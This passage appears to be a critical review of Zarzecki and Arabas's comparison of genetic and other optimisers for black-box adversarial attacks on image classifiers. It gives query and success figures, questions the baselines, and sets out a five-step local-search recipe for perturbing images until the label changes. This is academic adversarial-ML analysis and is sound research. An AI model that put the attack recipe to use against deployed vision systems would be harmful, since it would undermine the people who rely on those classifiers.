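| Genetic algorithm | 97.4% | 4.2 | 2,100 | 8,500 |
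| SHADE | 89.6% | 15.4 | 7,700 | 32,900 |
| JADE | 81.8% | 6.2 | 3,100 | 48,000 |
| Grey Wolf | 62.3% | 9.4 | 4,700 | 97,100 |
| INFO | 53.2% | 1.0 | 500 | 117,100 |

Zarzecki and Arabas call INFO query-efficient but limited in how often it succeeds. It uses a quarter as many queries as the genetic algorithm if only successful searches are counted, but nearly 14 times as many if failed searches are included. An attacker could avoid most of those queries by stopping INFO after a few iterations, since it hardly ever succeeds later. Comparing the two algorithms at several fixed query budgets would show the effect of stopping early, without assuming that every failed search runs to the end.

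### Whether genetic search earns its cost

The genetic algorithm did well against the other six optimisers, but random noise sets a high baseline in these tests. On 224×224 ImageNet photographs with a limit of 0.2 and no visibility penalty, six of the seven optimisers fooled the classifier ResNet-18 on 85% to 100% of images. Almost all of these successes came in the first iteration. At a limit of 0.01, no optimiser fooled ResNet-18 on any image.

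The effect of the search is easier to distinguish from that of the starting noise at a limit of 0.1. Without a penalty on visibility, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 55% of the photographs, again in the first iteration. With a penalty weight of 0.1, it succeeded on 90%. The percentages are all multiples of five, which is consistent with a sample of 20 photographs, so the gain may be seven photographs.

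Zarzecki and Arabas say the penalty draws the population towards small perturbations that cross the decision boundary. This is odd, because the penalty only rewards smaller changes. It is also odd that, without the penalty, 499 further iterations hardly ever turned a failure into a success, whichever optimiser they used. A fault that ended those runs early would explain both results. If so, the gain from 55% to 90% measures the benefit of searching over adding random noise, rather than the benefit of the penalty.

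The simple local search that the researchers used to look for local optima, called SGA-BSR, could serve as a baseline:

1. Start with the unaltered image.
2. Choose a colour value at random and raise it by a fixed step.
3. Keep the change if the objective score doesn't fall.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the label changes.
5. Take each altered value in turn and use binary search to find the smallest increase that keeps the label wrong.

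Step size determines how many queries the method needs and how visible the result is. The earlier linear classifier has 3,072 weights of equal size. If half of them are positive, the search ignores the visibility penalty, and no colour value reaches its maximum, then steps of 0.1 need about 2,000 queries to change the label and give an L2 of about 4.1. Steps of 0.01 need about 20,000 queries and give an L2 of about 2.7. The smallest L2 that can change the label is 1.8, but the method can't reach it because it only raises colour values. Spreading the increase equally over the useful half of the values would still give 2.55.

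On this classifier, the final binary search removes almost nothing, because every accepted change helped and the method stopped as soon as the label changed. The search also uses several queries for each altered value. It may remove more on a deep network, where later changes can make earlier ones unnecessary.

Zarzecki and Arabas leave the local method out of the tables that compare the seven optimisers, and they don't test the Square Attack, a random search from 2020 that they mention in their overview. An attacker would need both comparisons before choosing a population of 500. Random baselines have already accounted for much of the success of other evolutionary attacks, including the wrinkle attack and the patches that fooled ALIGN. The genetic algorithm also averages about 8,500 queries, with failures included, which is well above NIST's figure of 1,000 for recent black-box attacks,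 even with the loose L∞ limit of 0.2.
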